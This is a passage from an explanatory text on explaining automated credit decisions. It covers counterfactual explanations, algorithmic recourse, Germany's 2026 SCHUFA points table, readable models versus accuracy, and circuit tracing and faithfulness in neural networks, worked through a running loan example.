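Here x is the person's actual record, x′ is an altered record, f(x′) is the altered record's score and y′ is the score the person needs, which for Ana is 100. The first part of the sum is a penalty for missing that score. The second part, d, is the distance between the altered record and the actual one. While λ is small, missing the score adds little to the sum, so the best solution leaves the record almost unchanged. The computer raises λ step by step until the altered record scores close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck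 on a mediocre solution, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

This search suits neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with the input, better than collections of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, list other search methods researchers have used, including genetic algorithms and integer programming, which optimises over whole-number choices.

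Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the distance by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature usually varies, then adding up the results. They measure the usual variation with the *median absolute deviation*. To calculate it for income, the lender finds the median income, works out how far each applicant's income is from it, and takes the median of those differences. Adding up the changes without squaring them first tends to produce answers that alter only one or two features, which makes the explanation short.

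### How the distance measure picks the answer

Ana could have made up her missing 40 points with 20 more income or 8 more savings. She could also have done it with no applications and 2 more savings, or with a mix such as 10 more income and 4 more savings. All of these counterfactuals are true, and the distance measure determines which one the search returns.

Suppose incomes at Ana's lender usually vary by 10 and applications by 1. The table gives the distance of each change without scaling, then with scaling for two populations whose savings vary by different amounts.

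| Change to Ana's record | Unscaled distance | Scaled, if savings usually vary by 2 | Scaled, if savings usually vary by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 more income | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 more savings | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 3 fewer applications and 2 more savings | 5 | 4 | 3.4 |

Without scaling, the search would return fewer applications and slightly higher savings for Ana. Unless the lender set a lower limit on applications, the search would even return a record with minus one application, which also scores 100 and is only 4 away from hers. With scaling, the search would return a higher income if savings vary little among the lender's applicants, and higher savings if they vary a lot.

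Wachter and colleagues got results just as odd from real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest change that would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. When they measured the change by plain squared distance, the student needed a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. When they also scaled each feature by its spread, those figures became 3.5 and 33.1. With their preferred measure, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed, to 32.4.

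Scaling removes absurd answers, but the remaining choice is just as arbitrary. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that one lender's data might equate 5,000 dollars of income with a year in the same job, while a competitor's might equate 10,000 dollars with a year. The two lenders could then give the same person different explanations. Neither scale reflects how hard that person would find it to earn more or to stay in the job. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure a change by the money, effort or time it takes, but that differs from person to person and the lender rarely knows it.

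Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals to choose from. This helps the applicant but also reveals information about the model. If Ana learns all three changes in the table and guesses that the lender uses a weighted sum, she can work out that savings count two and a half times as much as income, and that one application cancels out 2 units of savings. Barocas and colleagues warn that lenders who want to keep their models secret will therefore resist giving many counterfactuals.

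### Five types of counterfactual

Even with a better distance measure, people can want different guarantees from a counterfactual. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine desirable properties of a method that produces counterfactuals and prove which combinations are possible. They identify five types of counterfactual, in two families. A *necessary reason* is a part of the person's record without which the decision would have been different. A *sufficient reason* is a set of new values that would change the decision, such as "savings of 10" for Ana. Amgoud and Cooper found that nearly all existing methods produce only one of the five types, a sufficient reason tied to one person's record.

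Their impossibility results show that no method can, for every model and every person, give an answer drawn entirely from the person's own record and guarantee that every change to the part it cites would alter the decision. Ana's refusal has no such answer. Her savings of 2 don't qualify, because with savings of 3 she would still have scored only 65, and a small enough improvement in any of her features would also have left her below 100.

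A method also can't always find new values that guarantee a different result for everyone who has them. Savings of 10 would have been enough for Ana, but an applicant with those savings, an income of 20 and 3 applications scores 60 and is refused. Nor can a lender solve this by sending the same advice to everyone it refuses. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always give a non-empty answer, give the same answer to everyone with the same result, and mention only values the recipient doesn't already have.

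### What a counterfactual leaves out

Even a counterfactual with the right guarantee describes changes to features, but people can only take actions, and one action may change several features. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses two features, income and length of employment. An applicant who needs a higher income might change jobs, but that resets the length of employment to zero, so the lender may refuse again. If the applicant waits for a pay rise instead, both features improve, and a smaller rise than the one in the explanation may be enough.

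How long each change takes also matters. Suppose the applicant could qualify with either 5,000 dollars more income or six more months in the job. If getting the rise takes six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. Someone who needs the loan immediately and can switch to a better-paid job would rather hear about income. Ana would also have to wait, because she can't take back the three applications she has made. For her, "no applications" means applying for nothing until all three are more than a year old.

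People also have goals other than credit. Barocas and colleagues describe someone considering a job change to get better health insurance. Following advice to build a longer employment record would help this person get the loan but mean giving up the better insurance. A higher income has benefits beyond credit, so it may be the best change even if it is not the nearest.

An explanation that covers only whether a loan would be approved also leaves out the interest rate. A lender might tell an applicant that a higher income would be enough, without mentioning that it would qualify them only for a high-interest loan. An applicant who wants only a low-interest loan might have to reduce their debt instead.

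The lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to help them run their own lives. They compare it with hiring a lawyer, to whom clients also reveal private matters. But a lawyer, unlike a lender, has a duty to act in the client's interest.

### Recourse

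These problems led researchers to separate explaining a decision from providing recourse, a way for the person to get a better result in future. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, argue that understanding a model does not guarantee recourse. For example, a formula that refuses everyone under 50 is easy to understand, but a 30-year-old cannot change the result for twenty years.

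Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue in *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) that people need recourse in order to trust institutions and to act as agents over time. Someone who wants to buy a house in five years needs to know that a refusal this year will not be final. As Karimi and colleagues report, the paper defines recourse as an orderly way of getting bad decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies overturned, one that works in many possible circumstances. The range of circumstances matters because a route to approval is of little use if it disappears when something else in the person's life changes. Their argument resembles Vredenburgh's point about planning, but recourse is a stronger demand than an explanation of the rules, because a lender could explain its rules fully and still leave some people with no way to meet them.

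Ustun and colleagues turn recourse into a search over actions. Given a record x, the computer looks for the action a that

minimises cost(a; x), on condition that the model approves x + a and that a is among the actions open to someone with record x.

The second condition rules out changes that nobody can make. Age cannot fall, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. For models that add up weighted features, like Ana's, the computer either finds the easiest permitted action or proves that none exists. An ordinary counterfactual search cannot prove this, because it may miss a change that exists. Ustun and colleagues repeat their own search to produce a list of alternatives, each altering a different set of features. A lender could enclose this list with an American adverse action notice. One item might be to reduce the number of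 credit cards from 5 to 3.

A lender can also use the method to audit a model before deploying it. Ustun and colleagues trained nine versions of a model on the records of 30,000 credit card holders, varying how strongly the training favoured using few features. The versions differed little in accuracy, but those with the fewest features left some people with no recourse and made recourse harder for the others. In the version with the most features, the median person had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles, which means overtaking a fifth of the population on it. In the version with the fewest, the figure was 39 percentiles. Some people had no recourse because one feature recorded whether they had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records whether they defaulted recently.

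In another test, the training data excluded everyone under 35, to imitate the absence of young people from credit histories. The median young adult then had to move a feature by 66 percentiles to change the result, compared with 14 when the training data included young people. The lender would not have noticed this difference by checking whether it could explain each refusal.

A permitted change can still be bad advice. One list of changes that Ustun and colleagues computed for a 28-year-old includes making one payment 60 to 89 days late, up from none. Restricting the search to possible changes can also remove the most revealing answer. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for black students included being white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. A search for recourse would have discarded that answer because nobody can act on it.

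### Actions and their effects

A search limited to possible changes still assumes that each feature changes without affecting the others. Karimi and colleagues object that changing one feature usually changes others. They would have the lender search for the action that takes the least effort, and work out the new record from all of that action's effects.

For this they need a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that describe how some features depend on others. Suppose that each extra 1 of income adds 0.4 to Ana's savings, so that her savings equal 0.4 × income plus a part that reflects everything else in her life. Their method then has three steps:

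1. Work out the part that is specific to Ana. With an income of 40 and savings of 2, it is 2 − 16 = −14.
2. Set her income to the new value, for example 50.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on it. Her savings become 0.4 × 50 − 14 = 6.

Her new score is 100 + 30 − 30 = 100, so she needs only 10 more income, not the 20 in the counterfactual. If she earned 20 more, she would also have savings of 10 and a score of 140.

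A counterfactual can also point to a change that would not work. Suppose a better-paid job would force Ana to move somewhere more expensive, so that each extra 1 of income cost her 0.4 of savings. She would gain 2 points from the income and lose 2 from the savings, so no pay rise would get her the loan. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing exactly the features in a counterfactual generally guarantees the result only if none of those features affects another feature in the model.

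Their approach also separates features that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score. A person who is advised only to "raise your credit score" has not been told what action to take.

In one example from German credit data, a 32-year-old man wanted to borrow 1,938 dollars over 24 months. The ordinary search found that he would qualify if he were six years older. The causal search found that he would qualify if he waited one year and asked for 800 dollars less, which would also shorten the loan by two months. Across 50 refused applicants, the ordinary advice required on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal advice with one kind of model and 65 per cent more with another. These figures are only as reliable as the causal equations. Karimi and colleagues estimated those equations by fitting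 straight lines to the same data, in which two features can move together without either affecting the other.

Wachter and colleagues had deliberately avoided causal models because they thought accurate ones were extremely hard to build and explain to laypeople, and unnecessary for some purposes. For example, if the lender has recorded Ana's savings wrongly, correcting that figure will not change her income, so it makes sense to treat the features as independent. Both sides can be right, because "with savings of 10 you would have passed" describes the formula exactly but doesn't explain how Ana could get the money. A lender that presents it as advice, however, is making a prediction about her life, so it needs at least a rough idea of how her income and savings affect each other.

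### What a particular person can do

An average effect, such as savings rising by 0.4 for each 1 of extra income, may be wrong for Ana, who might be supporting her parents and save nothing from a pay rise. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) therefore ask people about their circumstances before computing any advice. *Hard constraints* are features that the person cannot change, even if most people can. *Soft constraints* reflect how difficult the person finds it to change the others. In the simplest version, people only sort features into those they can and can't change. In more detailed versions, they also rank the features by difficulty or score each one.

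This partly answers the autonomy paradox, since the lender learns that Ana can't raise her income but not why. Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer truthfully, because a false answer would only get them advice they can't use.

In their experiments, hard constraints often made the advice less realistic or left people without any that worked. Soft constraints did less damage, but the method still sometimes recommended changing the features that people least wanted to change. Failing to find a solution is not a defect of the method when none exists. If Ana can raise neither her income nor her savings, the most she can score is 90, and any solution the search found would require changes she can't make. She is better off knowing that she can't qualify under this lender's formula.

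When Budde and colleagues took individual constraints into account, they also found differences between social groups in how demanding and how realistic the advice was. These differences did not appear in a general analysis. They quote Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's worry that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often while having the least time, energy, money and social connections to pursue it.

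Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, found that in mortgage data, women whom the model rejected were further from approval than rejected men, and so needed more effort to reach it, even when the model met standard tests of fair outcomes. Those tests compare measures such as approval rates and error rates at the moment of decision. Two groups can have the same approval rate while the rejected members of one need $200 more income and those of the other need $400.

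Fang and colleagues reduced the gap by adding a penalty for unequal effort when they trained the model. When they treated the features as independent, the gap shrank by more than half and the predictions changed only modestly. When they included causal effects, it shrank by more than 90 per cent, but the predictions worsened more and expected credit losses rose. The effort people need therefore depends partly on how the lender builds the model, and better-written advice cannot change that part.

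### When advice stops working

Advice that would work today may fail by the time a person has followed it. Ana might take two years to save the missing 8, and her record could change in the meantime. If she instead reapplies after a few months, and the refused application counts as one of her applications for the year, she has 4 rather than 3. With savings of 10 she then scores 80 + 50 − 40 = 90, and the lender refuses her again even though she did what it told her. In models that use age, waiting alone can have a similar effect.

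Ustun and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever the advice omits a feature, because people may change it without knowing that it matters. A lender could list the features that must not change, or ask for slightly more than the minimum to leave a margin. In Ana's case, savings of 12 would have made up for the extra application.

An applicant may also get advice on how to change the result before the lender has their full record. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, consider an applicant who is refused after giving only basic information and then supplies more, at some cost each time. They propose statistical guarantees to help the applicant decide whether to act on the early advice or wait until the record is complete.

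The model can also change, because lenders regularly retrain it as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. Barocas and colleagues note that retraining can also become necessary because many people have followed a lender's advice. They report that Wachter and colleagues therefore argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended change would get the loan even if the model had since changed. This would give Ana the certainty she needs to plan. After a recession, however, it could oblige the lender to make loans it no longer expects borrowers to repay, so the promise would be easier to justify if it had an expiry date.

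Most researchers have instead looked for *robust recourse*, which is advice that is likely to still work if the lender changes its model. The method starts with a range of models that the lender might use next. It then searches for the record nearest to the applicant's that a model picked at random from that range would accept with at least a chosen probability.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, show that this safety has drawbacks. The higher the required probability, the more the advice steers people towards records that closely resemble those of most successful applicants, which tend to be typical of the majority group. People get fewer options and have to make larger changes, and existing differences between groups grow.

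Ganesh and colleagues argue that the lender should carry part of the burden. When it retrains, it can usually find many models that predict about equally well, and it can choose one that honours the advice it has already given. Suppose Ana has reached savings of 10, and the lender's analysts offer it two new formulas of equal accuracy with the same threshold of 100:

| New formula | Ana's score with savings of 10 |
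|---|---|
| 2.2 × income + 4 × savings − 10 × applications | 88 + 40 − 30 = 98 |
| 1.9 × income + 5.5 × savings − 10 × applications | 76 + 55 − 30 = 101 |

Robust advice would have been for Ana to save 10.5, enough to pass under either formula. But the lender could instead adopt the second formula without losing accuracy, which would spare her the extra effort.

Ganesh and colleagues tested the idea with 7,020 simulations on 39 datasets. In each simulation, a model rejected applicants, who received advice and followed it exactly, and then a new model replaced the old one. The researchers counted how much of the advice still worked. They also proved that choosing among equally good models makes advice more likely to remain valid. However, they drew the old and new populations from the same dataset. After a recession, every model that predicts well might reject applicants who had followed the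 old advice.

### Similar people, different advice

Even when the model stays the same, two nearly identical applicants can get opposite advice. Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2023) that no method can prevent this for every model. "Robust" in the title refers to small changes in the person's record, not to changes in the model.

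The proof covers methods that give each person a single feature attribution, with one number for each feature. It sets two conditions. First, if a limited change would get the person a better result, the attribution must point towards such a change. Second, the numbers must change only gradually as the person's record changes.

A simple case shows why the conditions conflict. A lender grants loans of up to 10 under one programme and of 20 or more under another, but nothing in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by at most 6. Someone who asks for 11 has to ask for less, so the method must assign the loan amount a negative number, while someone who asks for 19 has to ask for more, so the number must be positive. If the number changes gradually between these two cases, it is zero at some point, and an applicant at that point gets no direction even though a loan is within reach.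 The method can avoid this only if the number jumps between negative and positive.

The result also covers counterfactuals, because a counterfactual can be written as a list of changes. It does not apply to every model. For example, it does not apply to the model Ana's lender uses, because the lender can always advise refused applicants to save more, and the amount they need falls steadily as their score rises. The result also does not rule out methods that give several answers, such as "ask for 10 or for 20", which is another argument for offering people a choice.

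### Explanation cards

An applicant who receives a single counterfactual can't tell whether it would still hold if their other circumstances changed too. Günther and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old with an income of 50,000 dollars and 4,000 dollars in her account. The bank tells her she would get the loan with 14,000 in the account. She might plan to raise her income to 55,000, save 5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

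Her plan depends on *monotonicity*, which here means that having more than 14,000 would do no harm. It also depends on *stability of the counterfactual*, which means that the advice would still hold if her other features changed somewhat, as her age and income will. She may assume *stability around the input* too, meaning that people with records like hers would succeed by making the same change. A counterfactual guarantees none of this, because it gives the result for only one altered record, and every record close to that one could get a different result.

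Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if each feature has a range around its suggested value such that the model approves every record within those ranges. They prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is not *informative*, meaning that it reveals nothing reliable about the model's behaviour beyond the result itself. Either kind is enough to make it informative, but monotonicity alone is not. The ranges can still be too narrow to be useful in practice, so the applicant also needs to know their size.

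They propose that the organisation work out the ranges and print them on an *explanation card* that accompanies the counterfactual. Their sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The applicant has no savings, and the card recommends opening a savings account and putting 100 Deutschmarks in it. It then adds the following:

- The advice holds for any savings above 100 marks, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.
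- Housing and other loans do not affect the result.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter it.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same advice.

The warning about the checking account is the most useful part, because someone opening one account at a bank could easily open both. A card for Ana could be shorter: "Savings of 10 or more will be enough if your income is at least 40 and you have made no more than 3 applications in the past year." She would then know that she could be denied the loan if she made a fourth application.

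The organisation has to calculate the ranges from its current model, so retraining can make a card out of date. Ana's lender could add a date to the card and honour the advice until then.

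## Mechanistic explanation: how the result was produced

An explanation card would show Ana which records the model accepts, but not how the lender's computer gets from a record to a decision. A *mechanistic explanation* describes that process. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end. In one of their examples, a nerve cell passes on a signal by releasing molecules, which cross a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next cell. To explain this, a biologist has to identify the parts, what each does and in what order.

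In Ana's case, the parts are the three numbers in her record, the three weights and the threshold. The activities are multiplying, adding and comparing. Machamer and colleagues note that mechanistic explanations stop at a level the field treats as basic. For a loan, that level can be arithmetic, since people who dispute a refusal don't ask how a processor multiplies.

A list of influences leaves out this organisation, which can mislead people. Suppose two people each learn that a payment default is the main thing holding back their credit rating. The first has just settled hers, so she loses points under SCHUFA's points table but can make up some of them elsewhere. The second has not yet paid, so SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells companies that ask that a default exists. Nothing else in his record can help him until he pays. The list does not show that the default has a different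 place in the process in each case.

Anyone who has the full mechanism can derive the simpler explanations from it. Ana's formula yields her shortfalls against any comparison group, the contrast with Ben, and every change that would have got her the loan. The formula can't be derived from the simpler explanations, because "savings of 10 would have been enough" is true of countless formulas.

The mechanism behind a refusal can include steps outside the model. If an employee typed 2 instead of 10 for Ana's savings, that mistake helped produce her refusal. The training that set the weight of −10 is a separate process, which explains why the lender has this formula but not how the formula produced Ana's result.

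### Recomputing a SCHUFA score

SCHUFA now offers nearly every adult in Germany something close to what Ana's formula gives her. On 17 March 2026 it replaced a scoring system that dated from 2016. Huertas reports about 250 data attributes in the old system (*The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*), while Hesse reports around 100 criteria (*Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). The new score uses twelve criteria, and SCHUFA publishes the points for each. Seven of them work as follows.

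| Criterion | Points | Who gets the fewest | Who gets the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | People who have just settled a default | People with no default on record |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0 to 117 | Three or more | None |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 to 99 | Four or more | None or one |
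| Age of current address | 0 to 94 | Under seven months | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | Under six months | 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | Under three months | 20 years or more |
| Identity check | 0 or 38 | None reported | Reported |

SCHUFA lists the other five as the age of the most recent credit line, the number of instalment loans taken out in the past year, the longest remaining term of any instalment loan, "credit status", and real estate loans.

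Someone with the maximum on all seven criteria in the table gets 762 points from them. If this person moves to another town and opens a current account there while keeping the old one, they lose all 94 points for the address and 35 for the new account, which leaves 633. They can work this out before moving, and they can also see how slowly the address points return. According to SCHUFA, they would have 6 after seven months, 63 in the tenth year, and the full 94 only after twenty years.

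The arithmetic is easy, but the counting rules take some care. A person who has lived somewhere for one year and 30 days still counts as having lived there for less than a year, and moves up a step the next day. Several inquiries within 28 days count as one. Huertas explains that an inquiry and the contract that follows it also count as one, whereas the old system counted them separately. At least one point value is missing, since a debt collector's inquiry can lower the score for twelve months, but SCHUFA's description of the payment criterion does not give the number of points.

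### What the points leave unexplained

SCHUFA says it counts the age of an address because people who have recently moved are statistically more likely to have payment difficulties. This explains the direction of the effect but not its size. SCHUFA doesn't say how much more often such people default, or why twenty years at one address should be worth more than twice as much as a verified identity. The complaints vzbv collected are often about this. One person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Another had more than 300,000 euros available, no debts and a score of 695. The twelve criteria don't include income or wealth, so this person could add up the points, get 695, and still not know why the money made no difference.

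The law also rules out some features, however well they predict default. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), the new section 37a of Germany's data protection act bars age, sex, names, account movements and address data from credit scores. It is unclear whether the length of time at an address counts as address data. Hartmann's *Schufa* (2026) still counted twelve criteria in October, a month before the section took effect.

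The ban applies directly only to automated decisions, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a joint position of the German data protection authorities. In other cases, the paper says, companies should consider the reasoning behind the lists in § 37a when they weigh their interests against the affected person's.

A person can also recompute a score other than the one used in the decision. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) summarises research by two German news organisations, which found that SCHUFA sells banks a separate mortgage score with different features and weights. Business customers can also buy information from a pool of up to 40 features, such as the number of a person's existing loans. Hesse reports that companies query the mortgage score about 300 times a week, and that SCHUFA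 denies breaking a promise, saying it never promised to offer only one score.

The old scores for individual industries remain available until the end of 2028. According to Huertas, only about a quarter of the companies that used them had switched by March 2026. A customer could therefore add up twelve numbers correctly but explain a score that the bank had not looked at.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

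SCHUFA says that its new score still predicts well and that its customers' tests confirm this, but Huertas gives no figure for the score's accuracy. Huertas also advises firms to check whether twelve criteria are enough or whether they need additional data or models of their own. If a bank adds these, it regains accuracy by using data or models the customer cannot see, and the published score becomes one input to an opaque decision.

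The accuracy a lender would lose by using a readable model depends on which one it chooses. The 11-percentage-point gap in the loan data described at the beginning was between boosted trees and a plain logistic model. An *explainable boosting machine* comes closer to the trees' accuracy. It gives each feature its own curve instead of a single weight, adds a limited number of curves for pairs of features, and sums the results. A person can look up every contribution on a chart.

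Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), who developed the software for explainable boosting machines at Microsoft, compared these models with boosted trees and logistic models in *InterpretML*. In one test, the models predicted from American census data whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Given one person who does and one who doesn't, the explainable boosting machine ranked the higher earner above the other 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 92.7 per cent for boosted trees and 90.7 per cent for a logistic model.

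Developers tend to find that their own method does well, so independent comparisons carry more weight. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models that add up curves with seven common alternatives on twenty tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a readable lending model built for a competition run by the American scoring company FICO, and reports that it was as accurate as neural networks.

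These results don't cover the newest models. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables so that it could make predictions for a new table without further training. On sets of up to 10,000 records, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. A lender with few records may therefore give up more accuracy by choosing a readable model than it would have a few years ago. Compared with the models that banks mostly use today, the loss seems small, provided the readable model is more flexible than one that gives each feature a single weight.

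### Tracing one output through a neural network

The full mechanism of a boosted-tree model is available but far too long to read. A neural network is harder to explain because its individual numbers rarely stand for anything recognisable, so researchers first have to find out what the parts are. The best-known method is *circuit tracing*, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

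Both papers call the parts "features", but these are patterns of activity inside the network, not items of information about a person, so the term here is *internal features*. To trace one output, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They train a second network to imitate part of the first one's calculation using millions of internal features, only a few of which are active for any given text.
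2. They work out what an internal feature stands for by collecting the texts that activate it most. One might respond to mentions of Texas.
3. They run a single prompt through the imitation and add a correction wherever it departs from the original, so that the final output is identical.
4. They calculate how strongly each active internal feature pushes each later one and the output, draw the connections as a graph, and remove the weak ones.
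5. They test the graph by suppressing or replacing internal features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" activating internal features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step and had not simply memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

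If a lender used a language model to make decisions, the same method might show which phrases in an application led to a refusal and through which intermediate steps. Researchers have already found signs of applicants' race and sex inside language models that screen people for jobs. But most traces are much less complete than the one for Dallas. Without corrections, the imitation chose the same next word as the original for only about half of the prompts tested. Removing weak connections typically shrank a graph to a tenth of its size and kept about four fifths of the behaviour it accounted for. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

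These figures measure different things and can't be combined into one share of behaviour explained. The quarter is also a judgement by the method's developers, about prompts they chose. The method takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point, and doesn't explain why it draws on those. A loan applicant could want to know exactly why the model drew on some parts of the application and not others.

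In later work, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace outputs through the model's own neurons instead of through an imitation of the model, which removes the imitation as a source of error. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject, and small groups of neurons handled the step from city to state in the Dallas question. These tasks are still far simpler than judging a whole application.

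In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small networks in which almost all connections are zero. The parts responsible for a simple task were about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary networks of similar ability. But sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary ones of equal ability, so a lender that wants a readable model would do better with a points table.

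### Several mechanisms for the same behaviour

More than one trace may pass every test. Suppose a programmer rewrites Ana's formula so that the program first subtracts twice the number of credit applications from savings, then multiplies the result by 5, and then adds twice the income. For Ana this gives 2 − 6 = −4, then −4 × 5 = −20, then −20 + 80 = 60. The original program treats applications as a separate penalty, while the new one uses them to adjust savings. Every applicant still gets the same score, so nobody could tell from the lender's decisions alone which program it used.

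Inspecting a neural network may not be enough to settle how it produced a result, as Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small networks on logical functions, such as "one or the other but not both", and then searched exhaustively for explanations that met the field's usual criteria. Several circuits within one network reproduced its behaviour, and a single circuit had several possible interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one algorithm fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it.

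The problem doesn't seem to come only from the small size of these networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if the translation between the two can be arbitrarily complicated. They also got a perfect match for an untrained language model that couldn't do the task. Researchers therefore have to limit how complicated the translation can be, and that limit depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

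Méloux and colleagues themselves reply that an explanation may not have to be unique. It may be enough that people can use it to predict and change what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose instead to choose between rival explanations by the virtues that philosophers look for in scientific theories, such as simplicity. A simpler account is easier to use and test, but there is no particular reason to expect a network to work in the simplest way.

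The first reply is enough for many of Ana's questions, because both versions of the formula predict the same effect from more savings or fewer applications. The difference between them would matter if the law attached importance to an intermediate step. The American regulator's withdrawn guidance gave the example of a model that uses an applicant's profession to predict their income. The reason the lender has to state could then depend on whether "projected income" is a step in the model or only someone's description of it, and two equally well-tested mechanisms might give different answers.

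### Who can use a mechanism

Ana can use her explanation because it involves just three multiplications. Most people could probably use SCHUFA's table too, with some patience. For more complicated calculations, a full account soon becomes too much for a layperson to follow, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a complex formula alone does not count as an explanation.

There is evidence that showing people even a short formula can make it harder for them to spot a model's mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its prediction. People who saw a formula with few features were better at working out what the model would predict. But seeing the formula made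 people worse at noticing when the prediction was badly off, for instance for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that information overload caused this.

The experiment is more relevant to the loan officer who relies on a score than to the applicant. Ana would be checking figures about herself, and she could spot a wrong one without understanding the mechanism. Someone else could then calculate whether the error changed the result.

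Experts need the full account to check the simpler explanations that everyone else receives. If the lender tells Ana that savings were the main reason, an auditor with the formula can confirm this in a minute and see which comparison group it depends on. The auditor would also notice a hidden bonus of 40 points for men. An auditor who can only submit invented applications would find that bonus only by thinking to test for sex. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors of AI systems who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss problems they could find with access to a model's inner workings, documentation and training data.

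Disclosing a formula does not prove that the company used it. The expert in the Austrian credit case also wanted other people's scores calculated by the same rule, so that someone could compare the stated method with actual results. SCHUFA's mortgage score shows why this comparison is needed even when a company publishes a genuine and complete formula.

The expert's position is weaker with a large neural network, because the lender and the applicant could each bring a witness with a different circuit, and both circuits might pass the usual tests. A court could still ask a narrower question, such as whether the refusal becomes an approval when the witness suppresses the internal features that represent sex. If it does, sex probably influenced the decision, whichever account of the rest of the computation is correct. If it doesn't, the lender is not cleared, because the same information may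 have reached the output by another path. A lender that used a points table could answer the question by showing the court the table, which is a practical argument for Rudin's view that high-stakes decisions call for readable models from the start.

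## Whether explanations made after the fact can be faithful

A lender that decides with 1,650 trees can't give Ana a calculation she could follow, so it has to give her a post-hoc explanation. She can rely on it only if it is *faithful*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and contrasts it with a *plausible* explanation, which people find convincing.

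### Convincing, accurate and informative explanations

An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who trust the answers with highlighted words will make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Asking people whether an explanation seems right is no better as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model.

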